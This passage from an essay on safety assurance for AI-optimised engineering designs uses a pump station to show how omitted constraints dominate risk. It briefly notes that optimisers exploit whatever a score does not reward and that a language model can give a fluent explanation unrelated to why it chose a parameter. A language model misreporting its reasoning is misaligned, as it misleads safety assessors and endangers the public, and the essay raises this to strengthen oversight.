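A simple calculation shows how much this step can matter. The chance that the design is unsafe is at most

$$p_{\text{written}} + p_{\text{missing}} \times p_{\text{broken}},$$

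where $p_{\text{written}}$ is the chance that the design breaks a written constraint despite the checks, $p_{\text{missing}}$ is the chance that the list omits an important one, and $p_{\text{broken}}$ is the chance that the design breaks an omitted constraint if there is one. Suppose, purely for illustration, that these are 0.1%, 5% and 50%. The total is 2.6%. Making the verification ten times better lowers it only to 2.51%, while halving the chance of an omission lowers it to 1.35%.

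The last factor, $p_{\text{broken}}$, depends on how the station was designed. A station that closely copies successful ones probably meets many constraints that nobody wrote down. If $p_{\text{broken}}$ were 10% for such a station, the total would be 0.6%. A loop that removes whatever the score doesn't reward raises $p_{\text{broken}}$. So with the same hazard analysis and verification, the optimised station can deserve less confidence than the conventional one.

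If the omitted constraint were one that defeats the relief valve, a 2.6% chance of a design error would be about ten times the 0.25% that engineers allowed for random failures in the SIL calculation.

### Is it enough to judge the design?

Some engineers would say that the existing rules already suffice. A pipe with too low a pressure rating will burst whoever chose it, and piping codes, N-1 studies and independent assessments would rule out unsafe designs regardless of who or what produced them. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors takes a similar view of the profession's rules. It describes AI software as a tool and notes that neither state law nor its own rules directly ban it. Engineers have also used optimisers for decades without a separate body of law for them, and designs by humans fail too, as when the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed in 1940.

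Many safety standards and laws rely on the designer understanding the design. The requirement for responsible charge does this explicitly, while technical codes do it implicitly by setting minimum requirements and leaving the rest to competent judgement. A code writer may not bother to forbid something that no experienced engineer would do. Experienced engineers also rarely use every allowance in a code at once, but an optimiser will if it saves money, and nobody may have considered whether the combination is safe.

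Reviewers also rely on the designer's understanding. When an assessor asks why a valve has an 8-second delay, the answer is usually informative, because a designer who can't explain the delay has exposed a weak point. A language model can produce a fluent explanation that had nothing to do with why it chose the delay.

The first view is persuasive where a rule is a check that the design can fail. An N-1 study finds an overloaded line equally well whether a person or a program produced the plan. The view is much weaker where the rule depends on judgement, because an assessor who sees only drawings and calculations can't tell whether anyone understood them. Classical optimisers raise the same problem, though an engineer at least has to write out the constraints before using one.

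Engineers could partly address this by submitting the scoring function with the design, along with a list of the constraints it checks and the hazards checked separately. The NCEES statement comes close to this, since it says that AI results should come with clear documentation of methods, data sources and assumptions. An assessor who read such a list for the pump station could see that power failure was missing, which she could not tell from the score.
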